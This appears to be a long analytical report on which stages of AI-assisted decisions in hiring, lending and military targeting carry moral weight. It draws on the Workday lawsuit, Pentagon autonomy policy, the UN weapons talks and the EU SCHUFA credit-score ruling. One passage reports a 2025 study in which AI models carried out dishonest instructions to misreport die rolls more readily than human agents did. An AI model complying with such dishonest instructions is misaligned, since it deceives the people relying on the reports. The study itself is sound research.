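# Which delegated subtasks carry the moral weight in a chain of AI-assisted decisions

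## The stages of an AI-assisted decision, and what control and accountability require

An AI-assisted decision is one that an organisation reaches in several steps, with software doing at least one of them. Banks choose borrowers this way, employers choose whom to interview, and armed forces choose what to strike. In ordinary speech, people describe the whole series as a single act, as in "the bank refused me" or "the algorithm rejected her". This shorthand becomes a problem only when somebody asks how much of the decision the organisation has handed to software, or who should answer for a bad one. Answering those questions requires examining each step separately, because software may change a great deal at one step and almost nothing at another.

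Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, which supplies personnel software to employers, shows the difficulty. Mobley, a Black man over forty who has worked in finance, IT support and customer service, alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer turned him down. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Judge Rita Lin set out these allegations in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), which let part of the case go forward.

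Workday says the employers rejected Mobley. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises filings of 10 November 2026 in which the company says that, as a seller of software, it "made none of the decisions" in dispute, and that each employer's own recruiters and managers decide whether to reject applicants. Mobley says the employers had handed that job to the software, and Judge Lin thought this was a plausible inference from the middle-of-the-night emails. Neither side has proved its account. The next hearing, on whether the applicants may sue as a group, is on 9 March 2027.

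But several steps lead to any such email. Someone writes the job's requirements and chooses the software's settings. A person or a program compares the application with the requirements. A person or a rule rejects the application, and then the email goes out. Mobley could have lost the job at any of these steps, and a different person or company may carry out each one.

### Six stages

In this report, a *chain* is the ordered series of steps, by people or machines, that leads from a population of possible cases to an outcome for one of them. It has six stages.

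*Specification* is setting the goal, criteria, data, thresholds and pace for the chain. In hiring, the employer does much of this by writing the posting and switching features on or off, and the vendor does the rest by choosing the data the software learns from. *Search* is finding the candidates, applicants or objects that anyone will consider. Workday's Fetch feature, for example, finds past applicants for recruiters to look at again. *Ranking* is scoring or ordering the cases found, often with a cut-off below which nobody looks. A *recommendation* proposes one outcome for one case, such as strike, refuse or interview. *Approval* is the authoritative yes or no that commits the organisation. *Execution* is carrying out that decision, by firing the weapon or sending the rejection.

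Ranking can be hard to distinguish from recommendation, and Workday has disputed the distinction in court. Its Candidate Skills Match feature extracts skills from the job posting and the applicant's materials, compares them, and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low" (or as pending or impossible to score). Workday argued that this neither recommended applicants nor screened them out. In the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin disagreed. She pointed to the grades and to Workday's website, which advertised "job recommendations", and held that participating in a decision covers more than automatically rejecting people.

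By the definitions above, a grade of "low" is a ranking. It becomes a recommendation when the employer treats it as a proposal, for example by telling recruiters to interview candidates graded "strong" and pass over the rest. If the employer linked the grade to an automatic refusal, the grade would also determine the approval. Workday says its software cannot reject anyone without some participation by the employer. That may well be true, but it does not establish how much the employer participated. Which stage the software performs depends on how the employer uses its grades, so it cannot be determined by inspecting the software alone.

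Approval and execution are separate stages, though they are easy to confuse. Workday's website combined them when it offered employers a way of "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward in the recruiting process", a phrase that covers both deciding on an application and acting on the decision. Circumstances can change between the two stages. A commander may have good reason to authorise a strike at noon on an empty building, but a family may have gone inside by the time the aircraft arrives, and carrying out the strike would then be a disaster. The stages can also fail in different ways. A lender that approves the right loan but pays it into the wrong account has judged the borrower correctly and made its mistake in execution.

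Keeping them apart also has a practical benefit. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind for handing tasks to AI systems, sort tasks partly by whether anyone can undo them. They count drafting an email as reversible but sending one to an outsider as irreversible. A refusal that the recruiter has approved but the system has not yet sent is still easy to correct. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, also insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. They want organisations to keep a continuous record of every stage from the source data to the effect, so that an auditor can find where a case went wrong.

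The stages are functions, and they need not correspond to separate people or separate times. One recruiter may search, rank and approve in an afternoon. A lender that adopts the rule "refuse below 600" has in effect approved thousands of refusals that day, before most of those applicants have applied. Later stages can also feed back into earlier ones. Mobley alleges that another Workday tool, the Assessment Connector, can detect that an employer disfavours candidates from a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. Workday says that the tool only connects employers to other companies' AI features. If the allegation is right, the employer's past approvals help specify the criteria for the next round without anyone having to write the preference down.

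### Automating one stage and leaving another alone

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) made a similar division well before the current generation of AI. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* distinguishes four functions that a designer can automate: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can automate each to a different degree.

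Acquisition corresponds roughly to search, and analysis to ranking. Decision and action selection covers both recommendation and approval, and implementation is execution. But acquisition includes gathering facts about somebody already under consideration, as when a lender pulls a credit file, whereas search means finding the person. Ranking with a hard cut-off also involves some of the selection that belongs under decision. Specification has no counterpart among the four functions. The model is instead a tool for specification, since somebody has to choose how far to automate each function when setting up the chain.

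For decision and action selection, the degree of automation matters because it determines how the person and the machine share recommendation and approval. The usual scale has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the machine suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person. The software behind levels 5 and 6 may be identical, but if the *reviewer*, the person who sees the AI's output before approval and may overrule it, is busy or unsure and doesn't respond, a level 5 system does not act, while a level 6 system goes ahead.

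A single figure for how automated a system is would hide most of the variation between its stages. Suppose one employer's staff read every application and its software only sends the letters, so execution is fully automatic and everything before it is manual. At another employer, software ranks all the applications and a manager then telephones each of the top ten. Someone might call both systems half automated, but an applicant would have a very different experience of each. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives a smaller example, in which a system carries out the user's chosen action at automation level 10, then suggests at level 4 something the user might learn from the data. For medicine, *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) recommends that designers choose the degree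 of automation separately for acquiring data, analysing it, choosing an action and implementing it.

The level alone does not determine how people will behave. The survey's studies of level 4 had conflicting results on whether experts showed automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. The stages also affect one another. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A recruiter who used to read three hundred applications and now receives ten names still has the power of approval, but does a different job and sees much less of the applicant pool. Automating only the ranking stage can therefore change approval too.

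### Three chains side by side

Military targeting, credit underwriting (deciding whether to lend to someone and on what terms) and hiring differ in most ways, but all three go through the six stages.

| Stage | Military targeting | Credit underwriting | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Commanders and their lawyers set the aim, the criteria for a lawful target, the civilian harm they will accept and the pace of strikes | The lender sets its tolerance for losses, the data that count and the score that earns a loan | The employer sets the requirements, the software's settings and the number of interviews |
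| Search | Sensors, intercepted messages and image analysis turn up people, vehicles and buildings | Marketing and pre-screening bring in some borrowers and miss others | Adverts reach some people, and software surfaces past applicants |
| Ranking | Analysts or software score how likely each object is to be a military target, or put targets in order of priority | A credit score estimates each applicant's risk of default | Recruiters or software grade each application against the posting |
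| Recommendation | "Strike this building with this weapon" | "Refuse", or "lend this sum at this rate" | "Interview" or "reject" |
| Approval | A commander with the authority says yes or no | A loan officer, or a rule the lender adopted in advance, gives the answer | A recruiter or manager, or a rule the employer adopted in advance, gives the answer |
| Execution | A crew or a weapon system releases the munition | The lender pays out the money or sends the refusal | The employer sends the invitation, the offer or the rejection |

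The stages are more alike across hiring, lending and targeting than the stakes are. An applicant for a job or a loan wants to be selected, so the harm falls on people whom the search misses or the program ranks too low. In targeting, the harm falls on the people selected and anyone near them. If a ranking program's scores run too low, a lender turns away good borrowers, while a targeting chain spares people, though a missed target may then attack troops.

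This also changes what a reviewer can do at the approval stage. An officer approving strikes has a file on each intended target, though perhaps not on the neighbours. A recruiter reviewing a shortlist usually doesn't see the files of applicants who were wrongly screened out, because they aren't on the list.

### Control and accountability

*Control* here means the ability to make the outcome follow one's reasons, including the ability to notice and stop an error. A formal right to overrule the machine is only part of this. A recruiter with that right has little control over a rejection if she sees only a grade and not the application, or if she learns of the case after the rejection email is sent. Control comes in degrees, and a person may have much of it over one stage and none over the next.

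*Accountability* means having to explain an outcome and bear the consequences if it was wrong. Other people assign it through law, contract or an organisation's rules. A legislature can therefore transfer accountability by amending a statute, but transferring control requires changing the software, the staffing or the time allowed for each case.

Control and accountability don't always fall on the same party, as a hypothetical that Judge Lin put to Workday's lawyers shows. Suppose a vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out every applicant who attended a historically Black college, without the employers' knowledge. The vendor controls who reaches an interview. Workday's counsel accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening before anyone could sue it for intentional discrimination. On Workday's reading of the law, the vendor would not be liable either, so it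 would have control without accountability. But US law also lets applicants sue over practices that disadvantage a group even if no one intended it. On that kind of claim, an employer might have to answer for a filter it could not see and had no chance to stop.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to leave this accountability gap open for vendors. The judge wrote that employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring to someone else, and that a company that takes over such a function may itself be liable, whether it uses clerks or an algorithm. Delegation therefore need not transfer accountability from one party to another, since both can be accountable at once, or neither.

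The ruling also made the kind of liability depend on the stage. Federal law treats a business that finds candidates for employers as an employment agency, which must not refuse on prohibited grounds to refer people. Employers and their agents, who reject candidates or advance them to interview, face different prohibitions. Judge Lin held that Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday found candidates for employers, so his claim failed at the search stage. It survived at a later stage because he had plausibly alleged that employers delegated the rejection of candidates to Workday.

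Long chains make both control and accountability harder, even when nobody intends to hide anything. Tomašev and colleagues borrow from the study of organisations the idea of a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. When AI systems hand work from one to the next, each may comply because the request breaks no firm rule, and a small misunderstanding at the start can pass down the whole chain. A person who has to explain the result may then find no point at which any human or machine weighed the case.

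### Three questions inside "moral weight"

The moral weight of a stage is how much it matters for what happens to people, for control over the outcome, and for who should answer for it. A stage may matter a lot in one of these ways and little in another.

The question about outcomes is the easiest to misread. It concerns how much the outcome changes when AI takes over one stage from a person and every other stage stays the same, a comparison called the substitution test. Necessity doesn't distinguish the stages, because removing any of them would break the chain. For example, a company can't reject people by letter without sending the letters, but having a script send them instead of a clerk probably changes nothing about who gets hired.

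Workday has made a rough argument of this kind in its defence. According to Bot Mutiny, it says the plaintiffs' declarations describe being turned down or hearing nothing back whether or not the employer had switched on one of the disputed features (112 employers had, and nearly 500 had not). This is weak evidence that the software made no difference, because people join such a lawsuit after employers turn them down, so their declarations would show rejections in both groups whatever the software did. A better test would compare rejection rates among all similar applicants with the features on and off. Even that would not be enough for the age claim at present, since Workday says the data the parties exchanged do not include applicants' ages.

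Delegating a stage to AI weakens control to the extent that it makes errors harder to notice and stop. This depends heavily on how easily someone can check the work. Tomašev and colleagues place mathematical proofs among the easiest work to check and open-ended research among the hardest. A reviewer can check a recommendation to refuse a loan by opening one file, but would have to repeat a search to check that it missed nobody.

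Who should answer for a decision is a normative question, and facts about outcomes and control inform the answer without settling it. One possible view is that people should answer only for what they could have stopped. Another is that an organisation should answer for whatever it sets in motion, partly so that it has a reason to keep control.

There are four positions on which stage carries the most moral weight. Some people say it is the final act, such as a strike or a refusal, because only that act affects anyone, and that a human should carry it out. Others say the recommendation is already the decision, because a reviewer with little time will rarely depart from a recommendation presented with confidence. Others point to the earlier stages of search and ranking, which determine which cases reviewers never see. And some hold responsible whoever set up the chain, because they chose the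 goal, the data, the thresholds and the pace at which everyone else has to work.

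## The view that the final act matters most

People who put the moral weight on the final act reason that a chain has produced only files, scores and proposals until a crew fires the weapon or an employer sends the rejection. They would let AI search, rank and even recommend, provided that a human approves the outcome and, at least where lives are at stake, carries it out. The US broadcaster WZDM quoted UN Secretary-General António Guterres expressing this view: "We cannot delegate life-or-death decisions to machines."

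Stated as an argument, the view has three premises:

1. People can undo errors in the earlier stages, and those stages harm nobody by themselves.
2. A person who acts freely, knowing what she is doing, is responsible for what follows.
3. An organisation that kills or excludes someone owes that person a decision by somebody who can grasp what it means.

The premises are independent. Someone who finds talk of what we owe people too vague may still want a human approver, because an approver can catch mistakes and answer for the ones that get through.

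### Whether anyone can undo the earlier stages

A wrong entry on a target list kills no one until someone acts on it. An analyst can still remove it, just as a recruiter can put an applicant back in the pile. Approval also comes late, when the most information is available, so a careful approver can catch a mistake no matter who made it. English judges once reasoned about accidents in much the same way. In *Davies v Mann* (1842), a man left his donkey on a public road with its forefeet tied, and a wagon ran it over. The owner had been careless, but he won because the wagon's driver had the last good chance to avoid the collision.

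This reasoning suits targeting, where the harm falls on the people selected, but it suits hiring much less well. Suppose software scores 300 applications and a recruiter opens the top 20. The other 280 applicants lose their chance at the job when the recruiter stops reading, and if the employer never writes to them, nobody performs a final act. Nobody had a reason to check the ranking, although anyone could have changed it.

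Searching can also do harm itself. An army that intercepts a whole town's phone calls to find a few fighters has invaded the privacy of everyone there before any analyst draws up a list. So the premise holds only in a narrower form, which is that an earlier stage is reversible if somebody will look at the case again in time to change it. Somebody often does this for a proposed strike, but rarely for an application below the cut-off.

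### The free and informed act

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, two legal philosophers at Oxford, gave the classic account of why responsibility tends to fall on the last person to act. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), they imagine a man who throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. If a breeze fans the flames and the forest burns down, he caused the fire. But if the flames are dying and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it. The breeze is part of the circumstances, but a free, deliberate and informed human act, which lawyers call an intervening act, breaks the causal link between the first man and the harm.

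The House of Lords applied the idea in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the dead man was an adult who had made his own informed choice. By the same reasoning, an officer who studies a proposed strike, understands it and orders it is the author of the deaths, and the engineer whose software found the building is not.

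But the officer has to know what she is doing and act freely. Suppose the stranger in the forest thinks the can holds water. He still pours it, but the search for a responsible person moves back to whoever mislabelled the can. An officer who approves a strike because the file describes a clinic as a barracks is in the same position. And if her superiors expect an answer within seconds and treat refusals as obstruction, it is doubtful that she acts freely.

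Even when the approver meets the conditions, other people can also be responsible. Kennedy was still guilty of supplying heroin, and in Mobley's case Judge Lin accepted that an employer and its software vendor might both be liable for the same rejection.

The argument also doesn't show that someone must approve each case for anyone to be responsible. For Hart and Honoré, a weapon firing by its own program would be more like the breeze than the stranger, so the commander who switched it on would be responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow disagreed in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that if a weapon is so autonomous that neither its programmers nor its commander can predict or control its choices, blaming them is unfair, and punishing the machine makes no sense. He may be right, but the commander would still bear considerable responsibility for releasing such an unpredictable weapon.

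### A decision by someone who can grasp it

The dignity argument is independent of who gets blamed afterwards. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), Peter Asaro compares the decision to kill with a court's decision to punish. Besides a correct verdict, a court owes the accused a hearing before someone who can weigh the evidence, understand what the punishment would mean and notice when a rule doesn't fit the case. Asaro argues that killing likewise requires a human being to consider the reasons for it, and that a state which leaves the decision to an automatic process takes life arbitrarily.

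Better software can't refute Asaro's claim, since it doesn't depend on machines making more mistakes. But acting on the claim may lead to more deaths. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines, which feel neither fear nor anger, might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Suppose he is right, and a machine would kill ten civilians in a town where human officers would kill fifteen. Most people in that town would presumably choose the machine. A defender of Asaro can reply that an army may wrong people more while killing fewer of them. That position is coherent, but anyone who holds it should say how many additional deaths they would accept.

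Ordinary warfare also poses a difficulty, because an artillery crew firing at coordinates twenty kilometres away knows nothing about the individuals under the shells. If dignity requires that the killer grasp who the victim is, a great deal of human killing fails the test. If it requires only that some human being considered the attack seriously, that person might be the analyst who watched the building for a week rather than the officer who approved the strike in a minute. The argument would then support keeping people in the chain, but not specifically at the end of it.

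For jobs and loans, the duty is weaker but still applies, and EU data-protection law gives people a qualified right not to face important decisions made solely by machine. A rejected borrower probably wants a reason and a chance to correct mistakes. A bank could offer both after an automatic refusal by having someone competent answer the phone, while a bank that employs a clerk to sign 400 refusals in a morning might offer neither.

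### What the Pentagon requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US military has no rule requiring a human to approve every strike. How much judgment the directive requires depends on which of two kinds of weapon the designers are building.

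A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and steer the munition. The operator must decide what to attack. That could be one vehicle or a particular formation of tanks, but "any tank of this model" would be too broad. So for these weapons the department requires a person to approve the target but lets machines carry out much of the attack, as a homing missile does after launch. People who defend "the final act" as a single thing should probably also separate approval from execution, because it matters much less who or what steers the missile if a person has properly chosen the target moments earlier.

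The department also permits autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further input once someone has activated them. Three senior officials must approve most of these weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces receive them. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships by shooting at incoming equipment rather than people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters that the directive didn't prohibit any particular weapon.

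With an autonomous weapon, then, people judge a type of weapon and a mission before anyone knows which objects it will hit. As with the lender's rule "refuse below 600", somebody has approved the outcomes in bulk and in advance. People dispute whether that is an "appropriate" level of judgment, and the department has left the word vague. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the phrase had not changed in the 2023 revision and was central to the American position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for not using the revision to clarify it.

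On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary asking what would reduce the risks if a revision sped up deployment, shortened testing or curtailed human judgment. Earlier that year the AI company Anthropic had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response as unprecedented coercive action.

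Other proposals would move the policy away from the final act. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the directive to mission planning because lawmakers worry about AI drawing up target lists, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS, another Washington think tank, would treat the whole sequence from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system. Both proposals would make little sense if human approval at the end were enough.

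### What Geneva left undecided

The international talks have also focused on the end of the chain. In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiaries and blinding lasers, asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without specifying what kind of instrument it would be. The Netherlands chaired the group and circulated successive drafts. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 states supported that view, as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports.

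The experts' report, adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Read literally, this description seems to exclude a weapon that cannot fire until someone presses a key, however little that person knows about the target.

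In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari raises a different problem with the wording. In a network of sensors, software and launchers, the components that spot, validate and attack a target may change from one engagement to the next, so it may be impossible to say beforehand which combination is the weapon. A rule about the final act needs to identify who or what performs it, and in such a network that may differ each time.

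Governments also disagreed about what human involvement should consist of. Reaching Critical Will reported that, at consultations before the March 2026 session, one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that doesn't allow meaningful human control or context-appropriate human judgment and control. By October, Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean weekly, reported that phrases about human control had dropped out of the text. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) thought the draft captured much of the agreement among states but called for several additional elements in any binding treaty. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC warned that people who use these weapons will probably not know whom or what they will strike, or when and where. This is an objection to uninformed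 approval as much as to absent approval. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), likewise found the report incomplete but good enough to start from.

On 21 November 2026, after some countries objected to the word "negotiate", the convention's 128 parties agreed to spend two years on "the elaboration of an international instrument". The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that most states had wanted binding rules, while the United States and Russia were reluctant. The parties have not decided whether the instrument will be binding, which weapons it will forbid, or which it will only regulate.

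### The moral crumple zone

Suppose a human eventually has to approve every strike. Madeleine Clare Elish gives a reason to worry about that person in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). When a complex automated system fails, she argues, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over the failure. This would protect the technology and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

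One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light showed whether the system had signalled a relief valve to close, but not whether the valve had closed. The valve was stuck open, and the operators misread the situation. They received much of the blame, though others had designed the panel.

Another case is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors brought no charges against Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She bore some of the blame, since she had been streaming a television show on her phone. But federal investigators found that Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and that the company had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

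An officer approving AI-generated targets could be in the same position. Her name is on the order, but other people chose the data, the software and the number of targets she must get through. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough for control. A deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, had drawn attention to the Pentagon's use of AI that year. If the witnesses are right, requiring a signature could be worse than having no approver, because it reassures the public and gives the organisation someone to blame.

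### Where blame goes in experiments

Experiments show that people shift blame by delegating, and sometimes delegate for that reason. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put participants in groups of four. One of them, the dictator, could either give everyone 5 points or keep 9, give 9 to a second player and leave 1 each for the other two. He could also hand the choice to the second player, who would gain just as much from the unfair split. Afterwards one of the two potential losers, drawn at random, could pay to reduce the others' earnings.

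Participants mainly punished the dictator when he imposed the unfair split himself, but mainly punished the second player when the dictator delegated and the second player chose it. They treated the delegate's choice much as Hart and Honoré would, as the act of someone who knew the payoffs and was free to choose fairly. Many dictators apparently expected this and delegated to avoid punishment. About 55 per cent delegated when they could be punished, compared with 17 per cent when they couldn't.

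*Hiding Behind Machines* (Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which people could delegate a task that might harm someone else. Delegating to a machine helped them escape punishment more than delegating to a person did. This supports the case for a human approver, since organisations might otherwise automate to avoid blame.

In many AI-assisted chains, though, the person acts after the AI. Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard, Michael Bruno and colleagues (2025) tested that order in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asking 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the bleed, 50 per cent found against the radiologist when the AI had also missed it, and about 73 per cent did when the AI had spotted it and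 the radiologist had disagreed. For the cancer, the figures were roughly 64 and 79 per cent.

These were hypothetical verdicts, and a radiologist with the scan in front of her has far more control than Elish's operators had. Still, the result suggests that approvers have an unpleasant incentive to agree with the system. If an approver accepts a bad recommendation, the system was wrong too, but if she overrules a good one, the error is hers alone. She may reasonably conclude that agreeing is safer for her, even when she has doubts.

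Another experiment concerns who carries out an act rather than who is blamed for it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan, Raluca Rilla and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they gave a machine a general goal on a range from accuracy to profit, only 12 to 16 per cent asked for honest reports. In related studies, participants wrote instructions for an agent to carry out, and human agents refused fully dishonest instructions much more often than AI models did. Misreporting a die roll is very different from firing a missile, and the models were those of 2024 and early 2025. But the finding suggests that having a person carry out the final act has a benefit that discussions of responsibility tend to miss, because a person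 may refuse an order to do wrong.

### Making approval real

Defenders of the final act can accept most of this and answer that Elish has described approval under bad conditions. They can propose giving the approver enough time, the evidence behind the recommendation and the authority to refuse, which would make her act free and informed again.

The Pentagon's directive already does some of this. Operators must have training, an interface they can readily understand, feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions off. The department also wants data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. But the directive sets no minimum time for considering a target and no maximum number of targets per officer, so an officer may not have time to read even a good interface.

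Time is also the expensive part of a proper check. If a system proposes 120 targets a day and each takes half an hour to check properly, the army needs 60 hours of work a day, or eight officers on eight-hour shifts. One officer would have four minutes per target. The army could hire the other seven or set the system to propose fewer targets, but either would give up some of the speed or savings for which it probably bought the software.

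An approver who can formally reject a recommendation may still lack real authority to refuse it. The mock jurors' verdicts suggest that she will hesitate to overrule the machine if she expects harsher treatment for a mistaken refusal than for a mistaken agreement. Her organisation would have to judge both kinds of mistake by what she could have known at the time, and let her send a case back without counting it against her. She can rarely secure these conditions herself, because her commanders or employers control staffing, quotas and disciplinary rules. They therefore largely determine whether her approval is a real decision.

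## The view that the recommendation is already the decision

An approver who has four minutes per case and expects more blame for overruling the software than for agreeing with it will usually agree. Some people conclude that the decision has already been made by the time the file reaches her. They argue that if a bank refuses nearly everyone who gets a low score from a credit agency, the agency has in effect refused those people, and the loan officer only signs the letter.

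People reason this way about offices that use no software. If a minister has signed every letter her private secretary drafted for ten years, a lobbyist has good reason to try to win over the secretary. Most people would suspect that the secretary was running the ministry, though the minister may have read each letter carefully and liked it.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice adopted a version of this view in a case about a refused loan. Courts in Germany and Austria have argued ever since about how to apply it.

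### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells businesses estimates of how likely people are to pay what they owe. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she said were wrong.

SCHUFA replied that her score was 85.96 per cent, which put her chance of not paying at about one in seven. It described its methods in broad terms but refused to list the factors in the calculation or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information, and that its customers made the decisions about contracts.

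OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who sided with SCHUFA. She then sued the state in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The lender was not a party to the case. *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* (Noguera, 2024) reprints the judgment of 7 December 2023 with a commentary.

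Under Article 22, people need not accept a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Profiling counts as processing of this kind. A company may still make such a decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

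SCHUFA's defence seems to fit this wording well. A computer produced the score, but a bank employee refused the loan, so no single company had made a decision "based solely" on automation. Noguera writes that businesses had generally believed that a person at the last step kept them outside Article 22.

The Court disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. It held that the calculation counts as an automated decision when the business receiving the score "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that "an insufficient probability value leads, in almost all cases, to the refusal". The Court did not itself investigate how banks use scores.

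The Court's other main argument was that ruling the other way could leave people like OQ without an explanation of their scores. Only a company that makes an automated decision must give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the bank alone had decided, SCHUFA would not owe OQ that information. The bank might owe it, but generally couldn't give it, because SCHUFA doesn't tell its customers how it calculates scores either. The Court called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and closed it by treating the score itself as the decision.

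This is a good argument for making SCHUFA explain its scores, but it does not show that SCHUFA determined what happened to OQ. A legislature could close the same gap by requiring agencies to explain every score, whoever makes the decision.

### Agreeing with a score and depending on it

The finding about refusals is more direct evidence of who decided, but it proves less than it seems to. Two banks could each refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. At the first, the loan officers also look at income and debts, and would have refused 97 of the 100 without the score. At the second, the officers would have refused only 40. Both banks agree with the agency equally often, but the score changes one outcome at the first bank and 58 at the second.

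To tell the banks apart, someone would have to give the officers the same files with different scores or none. The Wiesbaden court had some evidence of this kind. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the court observed that a poor score almost always led to refusal, even where the loan otherwise looked worthwhile. If so, the officers were not simply reaching the same conclusion on their own.

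The finding also concerns only low scores. A bank may refuse an applicant with an excellent score because she has no income, so the agency has at most a veto.

Even the veto depends on the bank. A score of 85.96 per cent is a ranking, in the terms used here, and it leads to a refusal only if the bank has set a higher threshold. A bank with a lower threshold could have lent OQ the money. This counts against the claim that the bank's part was a formality, but it doesn't refute the Court's weaker position, since the Court never held that SCHUFA was the only one to decide.

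### Two decisions in one refusal

The view is easiest to apply when no person intervenes between the score and the outcome. In Austria, a consumer applied online to the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft and received a confirmation, then a rejection about a minute later. The supplier had used a score from the credit agency KSV1870. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint against both companies with the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority.

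According to datenschutz-notizen, the authority reconstructed the process and found that no human took part. It held that both companies had made automated decisions. The authority accepted that the supplier needed its decision to enter into a contract, which made that decision lawful. It found KSV1870's decision unlawful because the agency had no contract with the applicant, no legal authorisation and no consent. The authority prohibited KSV1870 from calculating the applicant's scores for automated decisions without consent, and reprimanded the supplier for telling the applicant too little.

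The company that turned the customer away acted lawfully, but KSV1870, which supplied the number, did not. The difference comes from the exceptions in Article 22, which favour a business dealing with the person directly. It doesn't mean that KSV1870 did more to cause the rejection.

### How much proof the German courts want

In Germany the argument has mostly been about evidence, because a rejected applicant rarely knows what happened inside the bank. In March 2025 the regional court in Bamberg sided with an applicant. Based on letters that banks had sent and the fact that businesses pay for scores, it inferred that scores determine decisions. It awarded the applicant €1,000 and prohibited SCHUFA from producing and passing on the applicant's score by purely automated means.

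A month later the court in Bayreuth awarded €3,000. It reasoned that in highly automated mass-market lending, a bad SCHUFA result almost always leads to a refusal. According to the judgment (LG Bayreuth, 2025), SCHUFA adjusts a basic score up or down for the customer's industry and the kind of deal, with no human intervention. The regional court in Leipzig had gone further in 2024, treating an abstract risk of influence as enough. SCHUFA said it would appeal against all three rulings, according to PayTechLaw.

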